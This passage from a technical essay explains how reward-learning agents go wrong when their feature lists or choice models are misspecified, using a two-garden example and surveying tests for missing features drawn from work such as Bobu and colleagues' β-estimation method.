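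Zolnouri and Cayci analyse the remedy of computing the reward from the agent's belief about the hidden state. This belief depends on the whole history and comes from a learned model of the world, so errors in the model carry over into the features and then into the weights. The paper's bounds on the effect of these errors hold only if the influence of the hidden state's past fades quickly enough.

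The agent can also measure everything that matters and combine it wrongly. Suppose Alice minds Rob crossing grass only when it is wet, because the wheels leave ruts. The agent has one feature for grass and one for wet ground, and adds them up with a weight for each. Dry grass does no harm, so the weight for grass should be 0. A wet path does no harm either, so the weight for wet ground should be 0. But then wet grass costs nothing. To express what Alice wants, the agent needs a further term for the product of the two features. (Mindermann and colleagues did recover such interactions from linear proxies, but with a hypothesis space that contained the product terms.)

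Finally, the list can contain irrelevant features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to hand over a mug. In the demonstration, the arm swings past a laptop and stays near a person. The user may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or both, and the robot could even infer that the user likes curved paths. The robot describes each state by 19 numbers, so many such explanations are possible.

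Including irrelevant features differs from the other errors because the hypothesis space still contains the true reward, which gives those features zero weight. A demonstration with the person standing somewhere else would help distinguish between the explanations. If a feature is missing or too coarse, or the assumed form of the reward is wrong, every hypothesis may be false.

### Two gardens and one weight for grass

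Suppose Alice writes reward functions for two gardens. In garden A, crossing one grass cell saves 3 steps, and her function sends Rob across the grass. In garden B, which belongs to a neighbour, crossing one grass cell saves 5 steps, but her function sends Rob around it. No feature records who owns the grass.

For an agent with a single grass weight g, these choices contradict each other. Alice's choice in A suggests that a grass cell costs less than 3 steps, and her choice in B that it costs more than 5. With β = 1, the likelihood of both choices together is

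P(A: cross, B: round | g) = 1 / [(1 + exp(g − 3)) × (1 + exp(5 − g))].

This function is symmetric about g = 4 and peaks there, so if the agent starts with a flat prior over g, its posterior centres on 4.

| Cost of a grass cell, g | Probability of crossing in A | Probability of going round in B | Best plan under g | Divergence from Alice's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | Cross both | 3.36 |
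| 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Either in A, cross B | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Round A, cross B | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | Round A, either in B | 2.82 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.73 | Round both | 3.36 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions of a hypothesis lie from what actually happens. If P is the true distribution over choices c and Q is the predicted one, the divergence is

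D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log[P(c) / Q(c)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows without limit as the probability Q gives to something that does happen approaches zero. Alice always crosses in A and goes round in B, so P is 1 for those choices. The divergence for the pair is then minus the logarithm of the probability that g gives to them.

The divergence is smallest at g = 4, but that hypothesis fits Alice's choices in neither garden. It gives each choice a probability of 0.27, lower than the 0.5 of a coin toss. An agent that plans with g = 4 does the opposite of what she wants in both gardens, walking round her own grass and driving over the neighbour's.

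The best-fitting hypothesis can therefore lead to worse behaviour than hypotheses that fit less well. Suppose a grass cell in Alice's own garden is really as bad for her as 1 step, and one in the neighbour's garden is as bad as 9. An agent that plans with g = 4 loses reward equal to 2 steps in A and 4 steps in B. With g = 2 it would lose only the 4 in B, and with g = 6 only the 2 in A. An agent that ignored the inference and followed Alice's two functions literally would lose nothing.

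### Why more data does not help

If Alice makes the same two choices in another pair of gardens, the agent multiplies its posterior by the same likelihood. Each pair raises the odds of g = 4 over g = 3 by a factor of exp(2.82 − 2.63), or about 1.2. After a hundred pairs, the odds are about 250 million to 1.

After one pair, the standard deviation of the posterior is 1.9, and the agent gives 57% probability to values below 3 or above 5, each of which would get one garden right. As pairs accumulate, the standard deviation approaches 1.6 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. After a hundred pairs it is 0.16, and the agent has nearly ruled out every value that would be right in any garden.

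This is an instance of a general result. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study, in 1966, how a posterior behaves under a wrong model as data accumulate. Kelly, Warne and colleagues give a readable modern statement in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025). The posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis if there is one. Otherwise, under certain technical conditions, it concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, called the pseudo-true value. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of each hypothesis approaches a constant minus its divergence. The total log-likelihood is that average times the number of observations, so even a slightly smaller divergence eventually outweighs any prior that did not exclude the hypothesis.

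A larger hypothesis space solves the problem only if it includes the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates on the points nearest the truth in models with infinitely many parameters. The basic theory assumes that all observations come from one distribution, but a designer's signals do not. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give a preliminary extension to independent observations from different distributions, which is closer to the case of a designer who writes functions for many different gardens.

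The value the agent converges to depends on the mix of environments as well as on what Alice wants. With three gardens like A for every one like B, the posterior concentrates on 2.2, and the agent crosses the grass everywhere. With three like B for every one like A, the posterior concentrates on 5.8, and the agent never crosses. Alice wants the same thing in both cases. More data would only narrow the posterior around each estimate, though a builder who sees the estimate change with the training environments might blame a shortage of data.

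The posterior can even be too narrow to reliably contain the value it converges to. Suppose 200 gardens arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be like A or like B. Some series will contain more of one kind, so the agent's best estimate varies between series with a standard deviation of about 0.26. But the posterior in each series has a standard deviation of only about 0.16, so its 95% interval contains 4, the value it converges to, in only about 77% of series. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) covers the general case, where intervals from a misspecified model do not usually contain the pseudo-true value as often as they should.

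If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may become confident in one of them instead of settling on a compromise. If it considers only g = 2 and g = 6, each garden like A multiplies the odds in favour of 2 by about 15, and each garden like B divides them by the same number. After 100 gardens in random order, the counts of the two kinds differ by at least two in 92% of cases, which makes the odds for one hypothesis more than 200 to 1. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect for two equally bad distributions. It also cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford for a model with infinitely many parameters, in which the posterior always puts most of its weight on some bad hypothesis, although which one keeps changing.

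An agent might act on the pseudo-true value anyway, as the best it can do. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, examine whether this is reasonable for decision-makers in economics. In one example, which is close to reward inference, an analyst fits a linear logit model to choices that really depend on a nonlinear function, and then wants to predict choices in situations she has not observed. They identify prior beliefs under which acting on the pseudo-true value is right, but those beliefs treat the model's error as negligible, and small changes to them overturn the conclusion.

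Andrews and colleagues also construct intervals centred on the pseudo-true value that grow wider the worse the best hypothesis fits. Such an interval would suit the garden agent much better than its posterior, because it would stay wide however many contradictory pairs Alice supplied. Andrews and colleagues derive the intervals for a class of linear models, so reward inference would need its own version.

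### Too few features or too many

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that infers what a person wants with one that simply obeys. In each round, a simulated person orders one of ten actions, each described by ten randomly drawn features, and sometimes orders one that isn't the best. The inferring robot can carry out the order or choose the action that looks best under the feature weights it has inferred from all orders so far. Milli and colleagues measured how much more reward this robot earned than the obedient one, and how often it followed orders.

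With the correct features, the inferring robot gains from overruling the person's mistakes. If it plans for the average of a correct posterior, it provably does at least as well in expectation as a robot that obeys blindly. The simulations used a simpler robot, which acts on the weights that make the past orders most likely.

When this robot lacked some of the features, it could earn less reward than the obedient one. It also disobeyed more often than it should have, because it mistook orders based on a missing feature for errors. The robot in the two gardens fails in the same way.

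When the robot had extra, irrelevant features, it still did better than the obedient robot and eventually gained as much as one with the correct list. At first it obeyed more often than a robot with the correct list, probably because a longer list offers more weightings under which any given order is the best one. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

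The simulation makes extra features easier to handle because it draws each feature independently, whereas features in real gardens tend to occur together. Suppose the agent does have a feature for who owns the grass and another for whether there is a pond, and only the neighbour's garden has a pond. Respect for the neighbour and a dislike of crossing grass near ponds then explain Alice's two choices equally well. Seeing whether Alice crosses her own grass near a pond would distinguish the two explanations, but the agent may not have seen such a case.

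*Masked IRL* gives some idea of how much irrelevant features hurt reward learning when data are scarce. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model to ignore the parts of the state that did not matter for an instruction, and compared it with earlier methods that also learn from demonstrations and language. Their model performed up to 15% better and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The method also clarifies ambiguous instructions, which may account for part of this gain.

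Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested several feature errors in one system, in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*. Bilevel reinforcement learning has a leader that shapes the environment and a follower that adapts to it. In their simulated building, the leader sets the insulation and airflow of eight zones, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. The follower has its own penalties for temperature deviations, and the leader has to infer them from the follower's behaviour to predict how it will respond to changes.

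| Features in the leader's model of the follower | Leader's return (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Correct | −129.59 (0.88) |
| Squares only, although the true cost includes products of two temperatures | −128.40 (1.68) to −129.45 (2.33) |
| Three weights fixed at 1, 1 and 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8 | −129.94 (1.94) |
| Two irrelevant features added | −131.84 (1.60) |
| Five irrelevant features added | −130.92 (0.99) |
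| The three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.43 (2.50) |
| Leader ignores how the follower will respond | −153.21 |

Returns closer to zero are better. Irrelevant features lowered the leader's return by 1 to 2 points, and a wrong functional form caused no measurable loss. Fixing three weights at their true values caused the largest loss in the feature tests, about 12 points. This adds no false information but leaves the method less freedom to adjust. Each result averages only a few runs (five random seeds per condition according to the text, three according to a figure caption), so differences of a point or two mean little.

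These numbers are weak evidence that feature errors are harmless, because the leader's return does not measure how accurately it inferred the follower's costs. In the tests with products of temperatures, a leader that knew the true costs got a return of only −171 to −156. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the true costs are so steep that they distort the leader's learning steps, whereas their method infers a smoother version that is easier to learn from.

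The test with wrong weights is also less demanding than it looks. Kusaka and colleagues put the wrong weights on the three features along which the follower's behaviour varied least, and their method largely disregards such features anyway. They did not put a wrong weight on the office that matters most to the follower (true weight 30). An error in a feature that hardly varies has little effect as long as the environment stays similar. Lava, for example, didn't vary at all in Alice's training environment, so a wrong weight for it had no effect until Rob reached some. The experiment also concerns a follower that optimises its own reward, not a designer who writes a proxy.

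Overall, the evidence favours including a feature when in doubt. Varied data can correct the effect of an irrelevant feature, but no amount of data gives the agent a weight for a feature it lacks. If the data are not varied enough to determine a weight, however, a cautious planner has one more thing to avoid. A long list of features can also hide an omission. Bobu and colleagues warn that an expressive hypothesis space may explain an input fairly well even when the person wants something outside it, so the robot treats the remaining misfit as slight noise. The robot may then need many more inputs to find that no single hypothesis explains them all.

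### Features from language models

Until recently, a person had to think of each feature and program it, so long lists took a lot of work. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, hand this work to language models. Their method, EARS, starts from a short task description and the code that defines what the agent can observe. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, work out which of those aims can be measured from the observations, and write a small set of features as Python functions. For setting pandemic lockdown rules, the features might include the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the current rules and the hospital capacity.

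EARS then learns a weight for each feature from preferences between pairs of made-up trajectories. It creates each trajectory without running the agent, by drawing a random total for each feature from the language model's estimate of the plausible range. It chooses pairs that differ in at most two features and whose ranking the current data don't determine.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. Its rankings of trajectories were closer to the true reward's than those of reward functions that a language model had written directly. Those functions were often no better when the language model had a very detailed description of the true reward than when it had none, so the preferences EARS used mattered. These preferences came from the true reward function or from a language model, not from people.

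A language model can suggest features that a hurried designer would forget, and its suggestions may well have included one for the neighbour's grass. But EARS keeps only features that the agent can observe. If Rob's observations contain no property boundaries, no function of them can determine whose grass it is, and soil that looks like a path will still count as a path.

Language models can also shorten a list of features. In *Masked IRL*, a language model reads the user's instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. Hwang and colleagues then train the reward model with a penalty for reacting to the other numbers. Setting those numbers to zero would be simpler, but a single mistake by the language model would then remove a feature that matters. Because training balances the penalty against the fit to the demonstrations, the reward model can still use a wrongly marked number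 when the demonstrations give strong evidence that it matters.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to search for a complete reward function, written as program code, that explains an expert's behaviour. Code can express that grass matters only when it is wet, which a weighted sum of grass and wetness cannot. A person can also read the code and may notice that it leaves out who owns the garden, but only if they already know that ownership matters.

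The made-up trajectories in EARS carry a risk because each one consists only of feature totals. Suppose Alice is asked whether crossing one grass cell is worth it to save 5 steps. She pictures her own lawn and says yes. Her functions for the two gardens contradicted each other, which was a sign that something was missing. But her answers about made-up trajectories would all be consistent with a low penalty for grass, so Rob would drive across the neighbour's garden.

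## Testing whether any hypothesis explains the designer

Even the best grass cost predicted Alice's choices in the two gardens worse than a coin toss. An agent can detect this from the likelihood but not from the posterior. Bobu and colleagues, who had a robot with no hypothesis that explained a push towards the table, based a test on this comparison with chance.

### Inferring β together with the weights

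A builder normally picks a value for β and has the agent infer only the weights. Bobu and colleagues have the agent infer both. A high β makes the person's input very probable under a hypothesis that explains it, and almost impossible under one that makes it look poor. In the second case, a low β, which means she chose nearly at random, fits better. The best-fitting β for each hypothesis therefore measures how well that hypothesis explains the input.

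The test runs as follows.

1. The builder lists candidate weights w and candidate values of β. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues used 19 weightings of three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, with every combination equally likely at the start.
2. For each combination, the agent computes the likelihood of the person's input c. The denominator needs alternatives to compare it with, and the robot used 1,500 trajectories, obtained by optimising randomly drawn weightings.
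3. The agent updates its joint distribution by Bayes' rule: P(w, β | c) ∝ P(w, β) × P(c | w, β).
4. For each w, the agent finds the most probable β. If this value is below a threshold ε under every w, the agent raises a flag.

This test works only if the scale of the weights is fixed. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and w, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves it unchanged. Without a fixed scale, any hypothesis with a low β could be rewritten as an equivalent one with a high β, so a low β would not indicate a poor fit. Bobu and colleagues therefore scale every list of weights to unit norm, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Weights of 3 and 4, for example, become 0.6 and 0.8. In the grass example, setting the penalty for a step to 1 fixes the scale.

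Even with unit norm, no value of β counts as low in every task. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations, for instance one that the robot's features explain and one that they don't.

The right response to a flag depends on the setting. The robot can stop and ask the person what she meant, ignore the input and carry on with its task, or keep the joint posterior and plan for the average over β. If all the probability lies at β = 0, every w predicts the input equally well, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot starts learning a new feature when β is low.

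### Demonstrations of known and unknown features

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
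|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct weights in 10 of 12 | Correct weights, β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β under every hypothesis | Low β, with more certainty |
| The same, with the person in a different place | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some, low β in others | Low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
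| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several weightings favoured, no clear winner | Correct weights, fairly high β |

When people avoided the laptop or their own body from the original position, the test gave the right answer. But β can fall sharply even when no feature is missing. The peak for β was at 100, the highest value available, for one good demonstration of avoiding the laptop, but at about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together. It fell because two people had come too close to the laptop and a single β has to fit everyone's demonstrations. A threshold chosen from individual demonstrations could therefore wrongly indicate a missing feature when the robot pools them.

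Moving the person exposed a more serious failure. Some participants steered the cup away from their body and, in doing so, also kept it well away from the laptop. Because the two distances were correlated, the robot could explain these demonstrations using distance from the laptop, a feature it had. It concluded with high confidence that people wanted it to avoid the laptop. If the person later sat somewhere else, a robot acting on this conclusion could bring the coffee close to them and would have no reason to ask first.

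Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop. β was low for these demonstrations, and pooling all 12 lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation. More data helped because people had solved the same problem in different ways. Twelve copies of a path that avoided both the person and the laptop would have increased the robot's confidence in the wrong explanation.

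Demonstrations of keeping the cup close to the table produced the opposite error. The robot had the right feature, but it measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on its path. The best path by that measure drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations fitted the measure poorly and the robot treated them as careless.

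### Judging a correction by its wasted effort

A robot must respond almost at once when someone pushes its moving arm, and inferring the weights and β together takes too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, from the push alone. They assume that the person decides how the robot's known features should change and then tries to achieve that change with as little effort as possible. If the push took much more effort than that change required, the person probably wanted something that the known features do not capture.

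Their estimator is

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here u is the person's push, recorded as a list of forces on the robot's joints, and |u|² is the sum of their squares. The smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount is u*. The number of dimensions in which a person can push is k, and λ sets how strongly the model assumes she dislikes effort. The formula comes from maximising the likelihood of the push, whose logarithm is approximately

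−βλ(|u|² − |u*|²) + (k/2) log β + a constant.

Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives β̂.

Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the table, and a push has a downward part and a sideways part. The downward part alone would have brought the arm just as close to the table, so it is u*, and the difference |u|² − |u*|² is the square of the sideways part. With k = 2 and λ = 1, a sideways part of 1 gives β̂ = 1, and a sideways part of 4 gives β̂ = 1/16. In this simple case, halving the whole push without changing its direction makes β̂ four times as large, so a gentle push can look better explained than a firm one with the same purpose.

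The robot learns from examples which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues assigned aims to people and collected their pushes, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to those pushes and another to the rest. The robot uses the two distributions to compute the probability that its features can explain a new push. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights, and it leaves them unchanged if the probability is zero.

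In an offline study, 12 people each corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from a person, or the angle of the cup. The researchers then reran the inference with different lists of features, so that the same push could be explained with one list but not with another. β̂ was significantly higher when the push could be explained (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). This result compares averages, so it does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. β̂ also varied widely among the pushes that could be explained, because some people corrected the robot more skilfully than others.

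Another 12 people used the method live. They corrected a robot that carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's model included the feature they were trying to correct. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that assumed its features could explain every push. Regret in this study was the difference in feature counts between the robot's path and an ideal path that the researchers had fixed in advance and shown to the participants.

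When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes (p = 0.0046). They did not find the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct a cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

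### Why one proxy always looks explicable

Bobu and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other kinds of input, including proxy rewards, but they tried it only on demonstrations and corrections. The test is harder to apply to proxy rewards than to demonstrations, because a proxy produces behaviour that is best under at least one weighting of the robot's features, the proxy's own. In a demonstration, a person can guide the robot's arm along a path that is not best under any weighting.

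Suppose the hypothesis space includes the proxy c itself, scaled to unit norm, and the agent plans optimally. The behaviour φ(c) then earns at least as much under c as the behaviour of any other option c′. Dividing the top and bottom of the likelihood by the numerator gives, for the hypothesis w = c,

P(c | w = c) = 1 / Σ exp(−β[c·φ(c) − c·φ(c′)]).

Each bracket is zero or positive, so each term in the sum is at most 1 and never grows as β increases. With N options in the assumed choice set, the probability is therefore at least 1/N at every β, and increasing β never lowers it. This means the hypothesis that Alice wants exactly what she wrote fits best at the highest β the agent considers, unless every option is equally good under c, in which case β makes no difference. A single proxy can therefore never trigger the flag, which requires a low β under every hypothesis.

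Alice's first reward function for Rob would therefore have passed the test perfectly, although it ignored lava. So would a single proxy that she had tuned to work in several environments. When the agent multiplies the likelihoods for all the environments, the proxy's behaviour is still the best available in each one under the hypothesis w = c. Testing in more environments does not help as long as they all share one proxy.

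The argument has two exceptions. First, a learning algorithm may get stuck and produce poor behaviour under c. Some other option may then do better under c, and β can be low because training failed. Second, the proxy may contain a term that is missing from the agent's list of features, which would put the proxy outside the hypothesis space, but a builder can find such a term by reading the code.

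### Writing a separate proxy for each environment

Alice can contradict herself only if she writes more than one proxy. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had designers write a separate reward function for each training environment. They wanted to make the designer's work easier, not to detect missing features. A designer who has to write a single reward function for all environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. With separate functions, she can work on each environment independently, and the agent then infers the common true reward by multiplying the IRD likelihoods.

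They compared separate design with the usual method of designing a single reward function in two studies, in which participants set the weights with sliders. Thirty people designed rewards for navigating five gridworlds, and 60 designed rewards for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average over both studies, separate design took 51.4% less time, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Separate design still did significantly better when the researchers applied IRD to the single function too, so treating the functions as evidence instead of following them literally does not explain the whole gain.

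In further gridworld studies, separate design had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With two or all five, the methods performed about equally well. Separate design saved significant time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

These participants could not have exposed a missing feature. The researchers showed them the path that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to reproduce it. That reward used the same features as the sliders, so at least one set of weights was right in every environment. Ratner and colleagues call the weights that produce the desired path in an environment that environment's feasible set. The feasible sets in their studies always overlapped. Those for Alice's two gardens don't, because her choice in garden A requires a grass cost below 3 and her choice in garden B requires one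 above 5.

Such a conflict can appear only if the environments share some trade-offs. If the first involves only grass and the second only gravel, the agent can fit a weight to each, and no choice can contradict another. Environments with a few features each may be easy to design for, but the builder also needs some that repeat a trade-off in different surroundings.

Methods that choose environments to learn the weights quickly do not aim for such repetition. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first collect demonstrations in every available environment, then request more in the one they expect to be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain. Their method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But it assumes that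 the list of features is complete. Once the agent is confident about the weight on grass, it expects to learn little from another garden that tests only this weight, even if that garden belongs to the neighbour.

The likelihood also assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. If Alice copies her function for garden A into garden B and barely changes it, the two may agree because she was in a hurry. That would hide a contradiction she would have revealed by writing the second function from scratch.

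### The two gardens under the test

Alice's functions send Rob across the grass to save 3 steps in garden A, but not to save 5 in garden B. For comparison, suppose another designer's functions send him across to save 3 steps but not to save 1. A grass penalty anywhere between 1 and 3 explains both of that designer's choices.

| β | Alice's pair, at the best grass cost (4) | Consistent pair, at a grass cost of 2 |
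|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.91 |

At β = 0 both options in each choice are equally likely, so both pairs have a probability of 0.25. Raising β makes the consistent pair more probable and Alice's pair less probable.

The same happens at every other grass cost, as the flag requires. With a grass cost of g, Alice's choice in A is better than the alternative by 3 − g steps, and her choice in B by g − 5. These margins add up to −2 for any g. At β = 0, the slope of the logarithm of the joint probability is half this sum, and it only falls as β rises. The best β is therefore 0 for every g, and the agent raises the flag. For the consistent designer, the margins add up to +2, so the best β is above 0 for every g.

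One pair of gardens is still weak evidence. A designer with a complete list of features and β = 1 would produce Alice's pair by mistake up to 7.2% of the time, depending on what grass really costs her. With two such pairs, the figure falls to 0.5%. If the builder has reason to expect a more careful designer, with β = 3, a mistake is a very unlikely explanation for even one pair.

The result also depends on the agent knowing that extra steps are bad. Suppose it considers that Alice might enjoy watching Rob drive, so that each step adds 1 to the reward and each grass cell adds 4. In A, crossing the grass then gains 4 but misses the 3 that the longer route's extra steps would add. In B, going round gains 5 from the extra steps but misses the 4 from the grass. Each choice is better than its alternative by 1, so the pair has a probability of 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.91 at β = 3, the same as the consistent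 pair. The agent therefore raises no flag and concludes that Alice likes both grass and detours.

In their experiments with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more. This suited their features and planner, though they do not consider it necessary in general. With the two gardens, the test works only if the sign of the step cost is restricted. If the builder would rather not restrict it, adding a third garden with a very long detour could also rule out a love of driving, provided that Alice could have chosen the detour and didn't.

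### Tests of fit for human comparisons

Recent work on language models addresses a similar question about comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a score and assumes the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. This is the reward-rational likelihood with two options.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact condition for when such scores exist. It must be possible to assign each answer a positive number so that the odds of preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their numbers. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. If the data violate this condition, fitting the model finds the nearest preferences that satisfy it, measured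 by Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs in the data, which is the same kind of compromise as the grass cost of 4.

Some patterns of preferences fit no reward model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines Condorcet cycles, in which people as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability that the preferences contain a cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

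With real data, a tester has to distinguish such violations from chance. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for the logistic model. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops one for a wider class of models, which can use other functions to turn score differences into probabilities. With k comparisons for every pair of n items, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so detecting a departure half as large takes four times as many comparisons per pair. People who rate a chatbot's answers can supply these extra comparisons, unlike a designer who writes one reward function per environment.

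Alice's two gardens would also pass these tests. Each item has its own score, so the scores can rank crossing above going round in garden A and below it in garden B without creating a cycle. The contradiction appears only when the agent must compute all the scores from the number of steps and a single weight for grass. A builder who suspects a missing feature therefore needs to test whether scores computed from her features fit, because a general test of the Bradley–Terry model checks only whether any scores fit.

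*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) comes closer to this. Its covariates, which serve as features, are measured properties of a comparison, such as which team is playing at home. The paper proposes a measure of which of two models fits the comparisons better, and uses it to compare the correct model with versions that lack one or both covariates. To use this measure, the builder must already have a candidate for the missing feature.

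### What a low β leaves open

Alice may have set the grass penalty carelessly in one garden. She may have respected her neighbour's lawn, which no feature records. Or the form she filled in for garden B may have offered only grass penalties of 6 or more, all of which make Rob go round. The agent receives the same two proxies in each case, so it computes the same low β if it assumes the same options and features.

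The right response depends on the cause. If Alice was careless, more proxies will average out her mistakes. If the agent lacks a feature, more proxies of the same kind will only make it more certain of a wrong weight. If Alice had no other option in garden B, the agent should ignore her choice there, because it has probability 1 under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β does not show whether the hypothesis space or the model of how people choose is wrong.

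A wrong choice set can also leave β high. Suppose again that Alice can have only 5 or 6 grass cells and picks 5, while the agent believes she could have had 1, 3 or 5. If the agent considers the hypothesis that she likes grass, that hypothesis explains her choice very well, so β is high and the agent confidently draws the wrong conclusion that she likes grass. If it considers only hypotheses on which she dislikes grass, she appears to have picked the worst option, and the best β is 0, which is a sign that the agent has assumed something wrong.

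Noise is a realistic explanation even for large data sets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of human judgements about AI answers. It checks, among other things, whether people answer the same way twice and whether rewording changes their answers. The typical annotator was routinely inconsistent on similar prompts.

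People may also be careful about some features and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, so the likelihood depends on the sum of βᵢwᵢφᵢ over the features. If a person's demonstrations show no concern for the laptop, βᵢwᵢ is about zero for that feature. She may not care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0), or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it (βᵢ = 0). A unit-norm constraint can't distinguish these explanations, because it fixes only one overall scale and each feature here has its own.

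Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that people attend to should vary little, and the robot judges what counts as little from simulated trajectories that either pursue or ignore the feature. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, where 1 is the range of true rewards among the test trajectories. Asking for demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the result supports asking about a specific feature but does not test whether the robot can detect which feature to ask about. The method also needs a list of candidate features, since the robot cannot measure the variation of a feature it lacks.

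A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the reward. A test with limited data could easily miss an error that small. In the paper's experiments, though, the reward error consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to people's real behaviour.

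Researchers can study the model of choice on its own by using tasks whose true reward they know. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people a reward function, checked that they had understood it and then asked for their preferences. It compared how well two models of choice predicted the answers, one based on each option's total reward and the other on its regret. Because the researchers knew the reward, they could not mistake a missing feature for a flaw in the model of choice. Earlier work used behaviour on such tasks to fit a model of how people turn rewards into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes using such behaviour to learn to infer rewards directly.

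A builder could do the same for proxy rewards. Ratner and colleagues had participants write reward functions for a known goal. The β that best fits those functions would give a baseline for the designer's ordinary carelessness. If her β were much lower in a new set of gardens, carelessness would be a less likely explanation, though the agent could still be wrong about either her options or her features.

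## Finding out whether an option or a feature is missing

The builder can't tell what to fix just from a flag raised over Alice's two gardens. The agent may lack a feature for who owns the grass, or Alice may never have considered having Rob go around the grass in garden A. Perhaps she wrote her function for A in a hurry, and every draft she tried sent Rob across the grass. In that case, her choice in A is no evidence of how much she minds Rob crossing grass, and her choice in B shows that she would accept 5 more steps to avoid it.

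The two explanations call for opposite behaviour in garden A. If a feature is missing, Rob should keep crossing Alice's own grass and stay off the neighbour's. If an option was missing, Rob should go round in both gardens.

### Showing her both paths

The builder can tell the explanations apart by showing Alice both behaviours in garden A and asking which she prefers. If she now prefers going round, the agent was wrong to assume that she had already rejected that path. If she still prefers crossing, a missing option in A can't explain the contradiction.

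The missing option could also have been in garden B, for example because a form offered Alice only high penalties for grass, so the builder should ask the same question there. If we ignore mistakes for now, there are four possible results.

| Her choice in A | Her choice in B | Grass cost that explains both | What it suggests about her original functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Go round | None | A feature is missing |
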